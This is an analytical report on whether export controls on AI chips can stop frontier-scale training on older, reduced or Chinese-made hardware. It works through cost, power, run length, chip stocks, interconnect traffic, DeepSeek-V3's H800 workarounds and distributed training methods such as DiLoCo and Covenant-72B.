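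Rental prices also give a rough cost in dollars. IFP's figures work out to $0.47 an hour for a V100, $1.38 for an A100, $2.82 for an H200 and $5.16 for a B300. Renting enough chips for the GPT-4-sized run would cost about $55 million with V100s, $64 million with A100s, $42 million with H200s and $33 million with B300s. The Grok 4-sized run would cost about $1.5 billion with A100s and $800 million with B300s. The gap is narrower than in the cluster comparison because these prices include only the network the cloud company already provides, which for V100s may be too slow for a large run. Any one cloud company is also unlikely to have 54,000 V100s for rent in one place.

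A premium of this size might deter a company with competitors, but not necessarily a government, and IFP expects Beijing to subsidise at least part of the extra cost of H200 clusters.

### Power

Older chips also do less work for each unit of electricity. Epoch AI finds that the leading chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. If each server drew the maximum power IFP gives for it, the GPT-4-sized run would use about 51 gigawatt-hours on V100s, 38 on A100s, 19 on H200s and 12 on B300s.

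The cluster must also draw that power continuously. Over ninety days, the GPT-4-sized run needs about 24 megawatts with V100s, 18 with A100s and 6 with B300s. An ordinary data centre could supply any of these. The Grok 4-sized run needs about 420 megawatts with A100s, roughly the output of a medium-sized gas-fired power station, and 135 megawatts with B300s.

These estimates leave out cooling and other loads outside the servers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses a simpler rule, that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips. For the A100, rated at 400 watts, the rule gives 800 watts per chip, which is close enough for this purpose to the 813 watts per chip derived from IFP's server figure.

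Power can limit a frontier-sized run on old chips more than money does, because a new grid connection can take years. The power it draws also makes such a run harder to hide, since a government could look for unexplained loads of hundreds of megawatts. But a cluster that could repeat GPT-4's run in ninety days would look much like any other data centre.

### How long a training run can usefully last

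A developer with too few chips can run them for longer. The GPT-4-sized run takes 5,300 A100-years, which could be 21,600 chips for ninety days or 5,300 chips for a year. But the longer the run, the more a competitor gains by starting later with better chips and methods.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a formula. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and must finish at time T. If it buys chips and starts at time S, the run lasts T − S. The amount of useful computation that each dollar buys grows exponentially with the starting date, at a rate g, so the developer ends up with an amount proportional to

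e^(gS) × (T − S)

A later start raises the first factor and lowers the second. The rate of change with respect to S is e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1], which is zero when T − S = 1/g. The best run length is therefore one divided by the rate of progress. If several things improve at once, g is the sum of their rates.

The rates in the formula are natural logarithms of yearly growth. In its updated analysis, Epoch AI assumes that each year methods improve threefold and hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold. The logarithms of these figures, 1.10 and 0.30, add up to 1.40. Dividing one by that sum gives 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Because the inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

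The original report, which used lower estimates of progress, put the limit at 3.6 years with improving hardware alone. Adding better software cut it to 1.2 years, and adding growing budgets as well cut it to 6.5 months, because a developer who waits also has more money to spend. Epoch AI left budgets out of its update because it believes developers can add newly bought chips in the middle of a run. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues also considered a case in which the developer can add chips mid-run but must keep its original training method. At the older rates of progress, the limit in that case was 10.2 months.

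The limit is less firm than the word suggests. The same formula shows how much a developer loses by running for too long. At Epoch AI's rates, a twelve-month run still achieves about 94% of the best possible result for its finishing date, while an eighteen-month run achieves 70% and a two-year run 46%. A developer short of chips could reasonably accept the loss at twelve months, and might accept the loss at eighteen.

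The limit also gets longer when progress slows, and a control can slow progress for the developer it targets. If that developer cannot buy better chips at all, only better methods give it a reason to wait, so hardware progress drops out of the sum. The next table applies the formula to such cases and shows how many A100s each of the two runs would then need.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Yearly improvement in available hardware | Longest useful run | A100s for 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | A100s for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
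|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.35× | 8.6 months | 7,500 | 178,000 |
| 3× | None | 10.9 months | 5,900 | 140,000 |
| 2× | 1.35× | 12.1 months | 5,300 | 126,000 |
| 2× | None | 17.3 months | 3,700 | 88,000 |
| 1.5× | None | 29.6 months | 2,200 | 51,000 |

A hardware freeze alone extends the nine-month limit by only about two months, because methods account for most of the progress. Slower progress in methods extends it more. Anyone who relies on the nine-month limit is therefore assuming that the target will keep learning about better methods, from its own research or from what others publish.

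Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful. It treats hardware as improving smoothly, but new chips arrive in jumps, so waiting a few weeks usually brings nothing better to buy. It counts the full price of the chips against one run, although the owner can reuse them. It also does not cover renters, who, as Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge, have a strong incentive to wait and then use very many chips for a short time. They also accept that developers may not plan their runs as the model assumes, but argue that those who train for much longer or shorter than the best length will fall behind those who stay close to it.

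That defence works for a race between leading companies, but it is weaker for a government or sanctioned company that wants a particular capability and has no deadline. Under the formula, such a developer has a reason to wait before starting, but it may have little reason to stop once it has started.

Epoch AI looked at 38 large language models released since 2020 and found that training time at the frontier had grown about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate it would reach the limit on training time around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Once leading developers reach the limit, they can no longer add computation by training for longer, but a follower with old chips and shorter runs still can.

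### How long developers have kept using each chip

Developers have used the same chip designs for years, although always following the formula would mean training each new model on the best chips available when they started. In Epoch AI's records of 149 frontier models and 14 chip designs, the median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

The main difficulty in such a study is telling when a chip will no longer be used to train frontier models. Epoch AI found that 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models trained on the same chip were shorter than seven months. It therefore excluded any chip used to train a frontier model in the previous seven months, since that chip might be used for another. This left five designs from the V100 onward. Epoch AI did not know which chip was used for 24 frontier models, but it judged that only nine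 of those models could affect the result.

Frontier lifespans were shorter before the V100. The seven earlier designs had a median of 2.6 years and trained an average of 2.1 frontier models each, compared with 9.3 for the later designs. Epoch AI considers the later group the better guide because it comes from the period of large industrial training runs. The median for all notable models is also lower, at 2.1 years from the V100 onward, because it includes less popular designs that quickly dropped out of use.

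At the median, the H100 would leave frontier training in 2026 and the H200 in 2028. The newest chips also take time to replace their predecessors. In December 2025, a year after Nvidia began shipping Blackwell chips in volume, IFP knew of no published model trained on them. A control covering only Blackwell would then have covered none of the chips used to train published frontier models.

All these lifespans come from companies that could buy better chips. They show when an older chip stopped being the best choice for a leading company, which happens well before it stops being useful to a developer that can't get better ones.

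### How many older chips there are

Anyone training on old chips also has to collect enough of them. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales by dividing the company's revenue from each type of chip by an estimated price. The results agree fairly well with figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's estimates are 4.3 million and 2.5 million.

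The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly figures from early 2022 to October 2025. An H100-equivalent is a quantity of chips with the same total peak speed as one H100, so it can be used to compare different types of chip.

| Nvidia chips | Units sold | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.90 million | 0.28 million |
| H100 and H200 | 4.3 million | 4.3 million |
| A800 and H800 (reduced) | 0.24 million | 0.15 million |
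| H20 (reduced) | 1.5 million | 0.22 million |
| B200 and B300 | 2.5 million | 6.4 million |

The A100 row is too low because it only counts sales since early 2022, and Nvidia started selling the chip in 2020. V100s are missing. Even so, the A100s have far less total computing power than the Hopper chips. All the A100s sold since early 2022 have slightly less than one data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic, which Epoch AI estimates had about 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025.

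The GPT-4-sized run takes about 7,500 A100s over 8.6 months, less than 1% of those sold. The Grok 4-sized run takes 178,000 over the same period, about a fifth of the A100s sold since 2022, and nobody could gather that many from their scattered owners without attracting notice. The same run takes only 56,000 Hopper chips, and Nvidia has sold enough of them for more than 70 such runs at once. An assessor should therefore put A100s and Hopper chips in separate categories, because Hopper chips can still support frontier training and A100s no longer can in any realistic quantity.

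Estimates of the Hopper stock differ. IFP counts 3.56 million H100s, H200s and H800s installed by the end of 2025, and calculates that Hopper chips of all kinds supply 35% of the combined computing power of Hopper and Blackwell chips. Its total is probably too low, since Huang's figure is higher, at 4 million, even though it leaves out China and stops in October. Most of the difference comes from 2025. IFP assumes Nvidia made 160,000 H100s and H200s that year, while Epoch AI's figures to October add up to about 700,000.

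Older chips make up a quickly shrinking share of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also reports that shipments of Google's own AI chip, the TPU, came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about seven times the total for all the A100s in the table. The old stock therefore matters less every year for a relative aim, but its importance for an absolute aim depends on how many old chips still work.

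### Where the chips are

Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, which would make China's share roughly 1.5 million. This figure is only an order of magnitude, because the two estimates cover slightly different periods. The Grok 4-sized run would need about 160,000 H100-equivalents for ninety days, and China as a whole has several times that many. The difficulty for a Chinese developer is that the chips belong to many owners, who are already using them for other things.

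Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use to train and run their models, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from cloud companies. OpenAI reportedly rents under long contracts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* infers that its chips stay in its fleet for several years as newer ones are added. Much of the world's capacity is used outside the leading companies, for work such as image generation, biology, robotics and product recommendation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026). Monitoring only a handful of famous companies would therefore miss many of the older chips.

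Developing a model from the beginning takes more chips than the final training run alone. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final runs made up between 9.6% and 22.6% of spending on research computing. If the same shares applied to chip-years, developing a GPT-4-sized model would take between about 23,000 and 55,000 A100-years in total, including 5,300 for the final run. A follower could probably manage with less, but would still need more than the final run takes.

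### Wear and breakdowns

Old chips eventually fail, or their owners replace them. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at three to six years, though it says the exact figures are disputed. Nvidia sold nearly 80% of the A100s in the table in 2022, so those chips will be four to five years old by the end of 2026. Most A100s are already gone if chips last three years, but nearly all are still working if chips last six. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals. It expects this to have little effect on its estimate of the world's computing power, because most of that power comes from recently sold chips, but the effect on the number of A100s could be large.

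Retired chips may still work. A cloud company with limited electricity may replace working A100s with Blackwell chips, which do about three times as much work per watt. It can then sell the A100s. A control that applies only to the newest chips would not cover that sale.

Breakdowns also matter during a run, because when one server fails, the others usually have to wait or go back to the last saved copy of the model. For a given failure rate per chip, the number of breakdowns depends on the total chip-years, so using twice as many chips for half the time does not change it. Slower chips need more chip-years, so at the same failure rate, the GPT-4-sized run would have about eight times as many breakdowns on V100s as on H200s.

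There is little evidence on failure rates. Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook of OPT, a language model that Meta released in 2022. Meta's engineers could not train for more than one or two days at a time on 128 servers, because someone had to find and repair so many failures by hand. One stoppage every day and a half would mean about two per server each year. At that rate, the GPT-4-sized run on A100s, spread over 8.6 months, would stop about five times a day. The Grok 4-sized run on A100s would stop every twelve or thirteen minutes, so it would be impossible without much faster recovery.

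This is almost certainly too pessimistic for a competent operator today. At the same rate, training on the 200,000 Hopper chips in Colossus would have stopped about 130 times a day, yet xAI trained Grok 4 there. Operators have clearly become better at preventing failures or recovering from them. However, older chips may fail more often, and the OPT engineers were not using five-year-old chips.

Researchers still use the A100, six years after its release. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from a venture-capital firm, counts how often research papers mention each chip. The A100 was mentioned most often of these chips, with 15,327 mentions, almost unchanged over a year. The H100 and H200 together had 9,823, and Blackwell chips had 902. Mentions of the V100 fell by 34%. These counts lag behind current use because papers appear months after the work they describe,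 and most of that work involves far fewer chips than a frontier training run.

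## Checking whether the links between chips would hold training back

The chip counts in the previous section assume that thousands of older chips can work on one model at 40% utilisation. Slow links could make that impossible by leaving chips waiting for one another's results, so an assessor has to check the links separately.

### Four ways to divide a training run

The chips update a model's weights in steps, each based on a batch of text, often of several million tokens. Engineers have to divide this work among the chips. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to do so and works out the traffic each one causes. Large runs usually combine several of these methods.

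In data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process a different share of the batch. Each group calculates how the weights should change, and the groups must average their results before the next step. At each step, a group receives about two numbers for every weight in the model. This traffic usually travels between servers over InfiniBand, a fast network used in data centres.

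Tensor parallelism splits the multiplication inside a single layer across several chips. Each chip holds a slice of the layer's weights and produces only a partial result, so the chips must add their results together before the next layer can begin. They do this in every layer, once on the way forward through the model and again on the way back. Because these exchanges are large and frequent, engineers normally keep them inside one server, where NVLink connects the chips.

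Pipeline parallelism gives each chip or server a few whole layers, like the stations on an assembly line. Each station sends only the output of its last layer to the next station, and later receives an error signal back. This traffic is light enough for InfiniBand. The main drawback is idle time, since the last station must wait for the first data to arrive. With p stations and a batch cut into m pieces, a simple schedule leaves chips idle for (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m) of the time. For eight stations and 32 pieces, that is 7 ÷ 39, or about 18%. Newer schedules can remove nearly all of this waiting but need more memory.

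In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Expert parallelism puts the experts on different chips, so at every such layer a token's data must travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results must travel back. If the experts are spread across several servers, this traffic uses both InfiniBand and NVLink.

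### The traffic in one step

In this example, 1,024 A100s train a model with 70 billion weights on batches of 4 million tokens. The model has 80 layers, and each layer passes on 8,192 numbers per token. The chips form sixteen groups of 64, and each group has a full copy of the model. Within a group, each of eight servers holds ten layers, and the eight chips in a server share the work of every layer. One training step takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁶), or 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which the cluster completes in about 13 seconds at 40% utilisation.

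With two bytes per number, the formulas in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's paper give the following traffic:

- Data parallelism: a group receives 2 × 15/16 numbers per weight, or about 260 gigabytes. Its 64 chips share this, at 4.1 gigabytes each.
- Pipeline parallelism: a group handles 250,000 tokens per step. A server in the middle of the line receives 8,192 numbers per token from each side, about 8.2 gigabytes in total, or 1 gigabyte per chip.
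- Tensor parallelism: a chip receives 4 × 10 layers × 250,000 tokens × 8,192 numbers × 7/8, or about 143 gigabytes. The four comes from two exchanges per layer, each of which takes about two received numbers for every number in the result.

An A100 can receive about 300 gigabytes per second over NVLink. Its share of the server's InfiniBand connection is about 25.

| Method | Data each chip receives per step | Time over NVLink | Time over InfiniBand |
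|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 4.1 GB | 0.01 seconds | 0.16 seconds |
| Pipeline parallelism | 1 GB | Under 0.01 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| Tensor parallelism | 143 GB | 0.5 seconds | 5.7 seconds |

Data and pipeline parallelism barely slow a 13-second training step, whether their traffic stays inside the server or crosses InfiniBand. Tensor parallelism adds half a second inside the server, but would add more than 40% to the step if its traffic had to cross InfiniBand. Many real models have about twice as much tensor-parallel traffic as the simplified model used here, because they combine partial results twice per layer on the forward pass and twice on the backward pass.

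Even data parallelism becomes impractical between distant sites. If the sixteen groups were in different cities, each with a 500 megabit-per-second internet connection, a group would need about 70 minutes to receive the 260 gigabytes for one 13-second step.

### The size at which data movement limits a run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator to find how large a three-month training run can be before data movement holds it back. For a given chip and network, it tries every way of combining the four methods and picks the fastest. They place the limit where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. For H100s on standard links, that happens at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, forty times the size of Grok 4's run. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI has measured, the largest runs would reach that size in late 2027.

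The limit exists because traffic shrinks more slowly than arithmetic as engineers divide the work more finely. A chip's share of a matrix multiplication is like a block whose volume represents the arithmetic and whose surface area represents the data that enters and leaves. Halving every side cuts the arithmetic eightfold but the traffic only fourfold, so each operation needs twice as much data. Larger batches would keep the blocks big, but beyond a certain batch size, extra text in each step hardly improves the update.

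Slower chips tend to reach the limit sooner because a developer needs more of them for the same run, so each one gets a smaller block. The V100 fits this pattern, but the A100 does not.

| Chip | 16-bit speed of a server (TFLOP/s) | InfiniBand speed of a server (GB/s) | Bytes per 1,000 operations | Limit for ordinary models (FLOP) | Limit for mixture-of-experts models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
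| V100 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| A100 | 2,500 | 200 | 0.08 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 | 7,920 | 400 | 0.05 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |

The V100 and the H100 have almost the same link speed per operation. But the V100 is about an eighth as fast, so it takes about eight V100s to match one H100, and the V100's limit for ordinary models is about seven times lower. The A100 is a third as fast as the H100 but has 60% more link speed per operation, which more than makes up for needing more chips. A chip's age is therefore a poor guide to how well a cluster of those chips will scale.

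On these estimates, the links between chips do not prevent any of the runs considered so far. A run of Grok 4's size is a sixth of the V100's limit and a sixtieth of the A100's. The largest runs of 2026, if they have reached 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, would exceed the V100's limit but not the A100's. Cost and power would stop a developer using V100s well before the links would.

A run can continue past the point where link speed becomes the bottleneck, but less efficiently. Ten times as many chips work at roughly half the utilisation, so the cluster still does about five times as much. Delay sets a firm limit, because every exchange between chips takes at least a few millionths of a second and the chips must work through the layers and training steps in order. At about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, these delays alone would take up the three months, however many chips the developer had.

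Nobody has tested these estimates, because a test would take millions of chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider them reliable to within one or two orders of magnitude. They simulate chips that never fail, which makes the results too optimistic. But they may also underestimate how fast batch sizes grow with model size, and faster growth could raise the H100's limit to about 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

The estimates are also very sensitive to the speed of the links between servers. In the simpler version of the model, the limit varies with the fourth power of that speed, so halving the speed lowers the limit sixteenfold. For H100s, that would give a limit of about 10²⁷ FLOP, only just above the largest known run. A control meant to hold back frontier training through slow links would need to cover the network cards and switches that join servers, but the first US rule on AI chips covered only the connections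 on the chip itself.

### The interconnect condition of 2022 and the A800 and H800

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that had both a total processing performance of at least 4,800 and links that could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips. The rule was meant to stop Chinese organisations from building supercomputers, and chips with weak links seemed poorly suited to that. The A100 met both conditions, though its links only just reached the threshold.

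Nvidia responded with chips that did not meet the second condition. The A800 was an A100 with its NVLink bandwidth cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was an H100 with a similar cut, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025).

In the worked example, the slower links reduce training speed only a little. On A800s, the tensor traffic would take 0.7 seconds instead of 0.5, which makes a 13-second step about 2% longer. An H800 finishes its arithmetic more than three times as fast as an A800, so communication takes up more of the step. The same cluster built from H800s would be about 10% slower than one built from H100s, or about 20% slower for a model with twice the tensor traffic. These figures assume that the chips cannot compute while they wait, but good software lets them do so some of the time.

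The reduced chips also kept full-speed connections between servers. Zhao and colleagues describe servers with eight H800s and eight InfiniBand cards, one for each chip, at 400 gigabits per second. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume the same speed for ordinary H100 servers. In their model, the links between servers limit very large runs, so the cut to NVLink would lower that limit only slightly.

In October 2023 the US government dropped the interconnect condition, and the new rule covered both the A800 and the H800. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, argue that the original threshold did not adequately account for the models people could train on chips just below it. They also conclude that better software will defeat any threshold based on hardware performance. The A800 and H800 are weak evidence for this broader claim because Nvidia reduced their link speed but not their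 arithmetic speed.

Links are a greater obstacle for gaming cards. Gupta and colleagues explain that data-centre chips can read one another's memory directly, even in different servers, whereas gaming cards have to pass data through the server's ordinary processor. But Nvidia imposes part of this restriction through software, which is less dependable than a physical limit.

### How DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s

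DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented large model trained on a cluster with reduced links between chips. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) describes a run on 2,048 H800s that took 2.788 million chip-hours. The main training used 2.664 million of these and lasted just under two months. The rest went to teaching the model to handle longer texts and answer questions. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the whole run would cost $5.576 million.

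V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights in total. Most of its layers have 256 experts each, spread over 64 chips in eight servers, and send each token to eight of those experts. One additional expert handles every token. With this design, communication between chips would have taken about as long as the computation, so doing one after the other could have nearly doubled the length of the run.

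The engineers reduced the problem in several ways:

- They limited how far each token's data travels. A token can go to experts in at most four of the eight servers. Its data crosses InfiniBand once to each server, at 50 gigabytes per second, and then moves on to the right chips over NVLink at 160. V3 represents a token inside the model as 7,168 numbers, so sending it to four servers in 8-bit form takes about 29 kilobytes per layer, compared with 57 kilobytes for eight.
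- They made communication and computation happen together. A scheduling method called DualPipe pairs two pieces of the batch, one on its way forward through the model and one on its way back. While the data of one piece is in transit, the chip computes on the other. DualPipe starts from both ends of the pipeline, so each chip has to store two sets of layers.
- They set part of each chip aside for communication. An H800 has 132 processing units, and 20 of them, or 15%, did nothing but send, receive and combine data. DeepSeek-AI calls this inefficient and asks chip designers to build separate hardware for the task.
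- They used 8-bit numbers for most of the heavy arithmetic and for the data sent to the experts. This halves the outgoing traffic compared with 16 bits, as well as speeding up the arithmetic. The results coming back stayed at 16 bits to protect accuracy.

They also avoided tensor parallelism, which depends most on the link that Nvidia had slowed. Each chip then had to hold more of the model, so they saved memory elsewhere, for example by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.

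Performance was close to normal. V3's size and main training time imply that each H800 averaged about 340 trillion operations per second. That is 35% of its 16-bit speed, not far below the 40% assumed in the previous section. It is only 17% of its 8-bit speed, the stricter comparison because most of the heavy arithmetic used 8 bits.

### What the workarounds cost and what they do not prove

DeepSeek-AI gives no figure for the engineers' time, but the work was clearly demanding. The team wrote its own training software from scratch and tuned the communication code with low-level chip instructions. It also had to correct a weakness in the H800's 8-bit arithmetic, which keeps only about 14 bits of precision when adding long series of numbers. In an early test, this caused errors of nearly 2%. To fix it, the engineers moved the partial sums to more precise parts of the chip at regular intervals.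 They checked the method on two smaller models, and the training error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run.

The $5.576 million figure leaves out all of this, along with earlier research and smaller experiments. If the final run used the same share of DeepSeek's research computing as final runs did at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the computing behind V3 cost between about $25 million and $58 million. An organisation with less skilled engineers would probably have got less out of the same chips. DeepSeek published its methods, so the next organisation to try will have an easier time.

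The case proves that slowing NVLink alone did not prevent a competitive model. It does not show whether the A100 or V100 would have sufficed, since both are slower and could not have used DeepSeek's 8-bit method. It also does not show the effect of slow networks between servers, because DeepSeek had fast ones. The run was about 150 times smaller than Grok 4's, and a cluster of 2,048 chips avoids many of the problems of one with 100,000. V3's design also suited its hardware unusually well. How much the slower NVLink held training back remains unknown, because nobody has published a matching run on H100s, and some of the same workarounds would have helped on those chips too.

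### Training with fewer exchanges

Everything so far assumes that all the chips are in one data centre. Researchers have looked for ways to train one model at several sites over much slower connections, mainly by having the sites exchange results less often.

The oldest of these methods is local stochastic gradient descent (local SGD), a variant of the standard procedure for adjusting weights. Each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then the groups average their weights and start again from the average. If they do this every hundred steps instead of every step, the traffic falls a hundredfold. But the copies drift apart between averages, so the averaged model can be worse than one trained in the normal way.

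DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, deals with the drift by changing how the groups combine their results. It treats the difference between the old shared weights and each group's new weights as a suggested direction of change:

new shared weights = old shared weights − α × average of (old shared weights − each group's weights)

When α is one, this is ordinary averaging. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries part of the previous change into the next and produces much better models than averaging alone.

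DiLoCo still sends the whole model in one burst, so the connection is idle most of the time and overloaded at the end of each round. Streaming DiLoCo divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times. Training continues while a fragment is in transit, and a delay of a few steps does little harm.

Both methods still make every group wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google method that removes this requirement. A central program collects fragments from whichever groups are ready, waits briefly for others if there is time to spare, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. A group that breaks down catches up when it returns.

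Breakdowns were one of the main problems with old chips, so it matters how well the method tolerates them. Douillard and colleagues simulated clusters in which each chip failed once a year on average, about four times the rate implied by Meta's OPT logbook. With 150,000 chips, an ordinary run that had to halt for repairs spent 72% of its time on useful work. A run that could continue on the remaining chips spent 88%, and Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups spent 98%. A Grok 4-sized run on A100s would need a cluster of about this size. However, only the failure simulations were at that scale. The real experiments used thousands of chips at most, and the model trained longest had 5 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens, which is about 3 × 10²² FLOP.

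The method can also combine different chips in one run. Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion weights on two types of Google's TPU. The slowest group of chips was already 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers added a further 10% variation in speed. When all the groups waited for one another, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo raised this to 100%, and the model's average scores stayed about the same, going from 54.4 to 55.3 on text tests and from 37.6 to 37.0 on image tests. The researchers expect developers to use the method to add older chips to a run.

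This would help anyone with a mixed stock of chips, but the experiment was an easy case because its chips differed in speed by far less than the threefold gap between an A100 and an H100. That holds whether the chips were v5e and v5p TPUs, which belong to the same generation and are listed in the paper's text, or v6e and v5p, which are listed in its results table. A developer could make up for the threefold gap by putting three times as many chips in each A100 group as in each H100 group, but nobody has published a large run that does so.

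### The largest published runs over the internet

The strongest evidence comes from groups that trained models on chips in different places, linked by ordinary internet connections. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 used up to 112 H100s in fourteen servers. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and larger run that anyone with suitable hardware could join. Each participant needed at least eight B200s. Up to twenty participants contributed to each round, with an average of 16.9, and at least seventy took part at some point.

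The table gives the size of these runs, calculated by the six-operations rule, with DeepSeek-V3 for comparison. Lidin and colleagues also describe Consilience, a run by the Psyche Foundation.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Training computation (FLOP) | How many times larger Grok 4's run was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,300 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 |
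| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (one cluster) | 37 billion used per token | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 150 |

The largest training run over the internet grew eightfold in the fifteen months between the reports on INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, or about fivefold a year. Frontier runs have grown at the same rate, so these two runs give no sign that the gap is closing. If controls aim to keep training below a fixed level, the gap matters less than the size internet runs have already reached. Covenant-72B used almost five times the 10²³ FLOP at which the 2023 US order would have required reports on biological models.

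Covenant-72B is also a reasonably good model for its size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. The comparison is loose because the two models were trained on different data, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. Consilience scored 24.2%, no better than guessing, so a large training run over the internet does not always produce a useful model.

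Most of the progress between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B came from compression. INTELLECT-1's groups computed for about 38 minutes and then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging results. In Covenant-72B, each participant sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes to the weights, rounded to two bits each, and kept the rest to add to the next round. This cut the data sent by a factor of 146. Lidin and colleagues report that 20 minutes of computing needed only 70 seconds of communication, though the model was seven times as large as INTELLECT-1.

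The 94.5% "compute utilization" that Lidin and colleagues report is the share of time spent computing. Judging by the amount of text processed in each round, the chips ran at only about a quarter of their theoretical 16-bit speed during that time. The reported connection speed is hard to reconcile with the 70-second exchange. A compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, so collecting nineteen of them at the stated limit of 500 megabits per second would take about ten minutes. The figures would roughly agree if the limit applied to each chip rather than each server. Even if the exchange took ten minutes, participants would have spent more than 60% of their time computing.

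Training across data centres is easier for companies with their own fibre connections between them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary source, describes a Decoupled DiLoCo run that trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The model matched one trained in a single data centre.

It is unclear whether these methods would work at frontier scale. Douillard and colleagues find that Decoupled DiLoCo compares better with ordinary training as models grow, but their largest model had only 9 billion weights. A run a thousand times the size of Covenant-72B would need far more participants or much larger ones. Adding participants increases the amount of text in each round, which eventually runs into the same limit on useful batch size that an ordinary cluster faces. The possibility of training this way matters most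 for rules that assume a large run must take place in one large cluster, as some registration proposals do.

None of the internet runs used older chips, and the methods still require some fast links. Each participant in Covenant-72B had to hold and train a complete copy of the model. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 1.2 terabytes for a model of that size, while a server with eight 80-gigabyte A100s has 640 gigabytes. A participant with A100s would therefore need at least two servers joined by a fast link, or have to keep part of the data in slower memory.

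## Judging modified and Chinese-made chips by what has been trained on them

The estimates of cost and link speed so far are based on specifications, which give a chip's maximum performance. A finished model is stronger evidence, because someone has already gathered the chips, kept them running and used them to train something useful. This evidence matters most for hardware that datasheets describe poorly, such as gaming cards rebuilt for servers and Chinese chips joined into very large systems.

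### Gaming cards with more memory

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on a standard H100. Workshops in China have sold 4090s rebuilt with 48 gigabytes and a cooler that fits inside a server. The extra memory lets fewer cards hold one copy of a model. Training usually takes 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights needs 1.12 terabytes, which would fill at least 47 ordinary cards or 24 rebuilt ones.

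Rebuilding a 4090 does not speed up its links to other chips. The card has no NVLink, so its data travels over the slower PCIe connector. The 143 gigabytes of tensor traffic in the earlier worked example would take about 4.5 seconds per step, compared with half a second on A100s. Gupta and colleagues report that in June 2024 the start-up Tiny Corp published altered drivers that removed Nvidia's software block on direct memory access between 4090s. They also cite press reports that Chinese companies use 4090s and older 3090s for AI.

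The Chinese developers that have named the hardware behind their largest models all report using data-centre chips. Rebuilt gaming cards seem better suited to running and adapting existing models. But they weaken the argument for exempting gaming cards from a control, because a workshop can remove one of the main limits that separate gaming cards from data-centre hardware.

### Many weaker chips in one system

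Huawei tries to compensate for its slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips on a single network. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* how any chip can exchange data directly with any other at high speed. In an ordinary Hopper cluster, only the eight chips in a server have links that fast.

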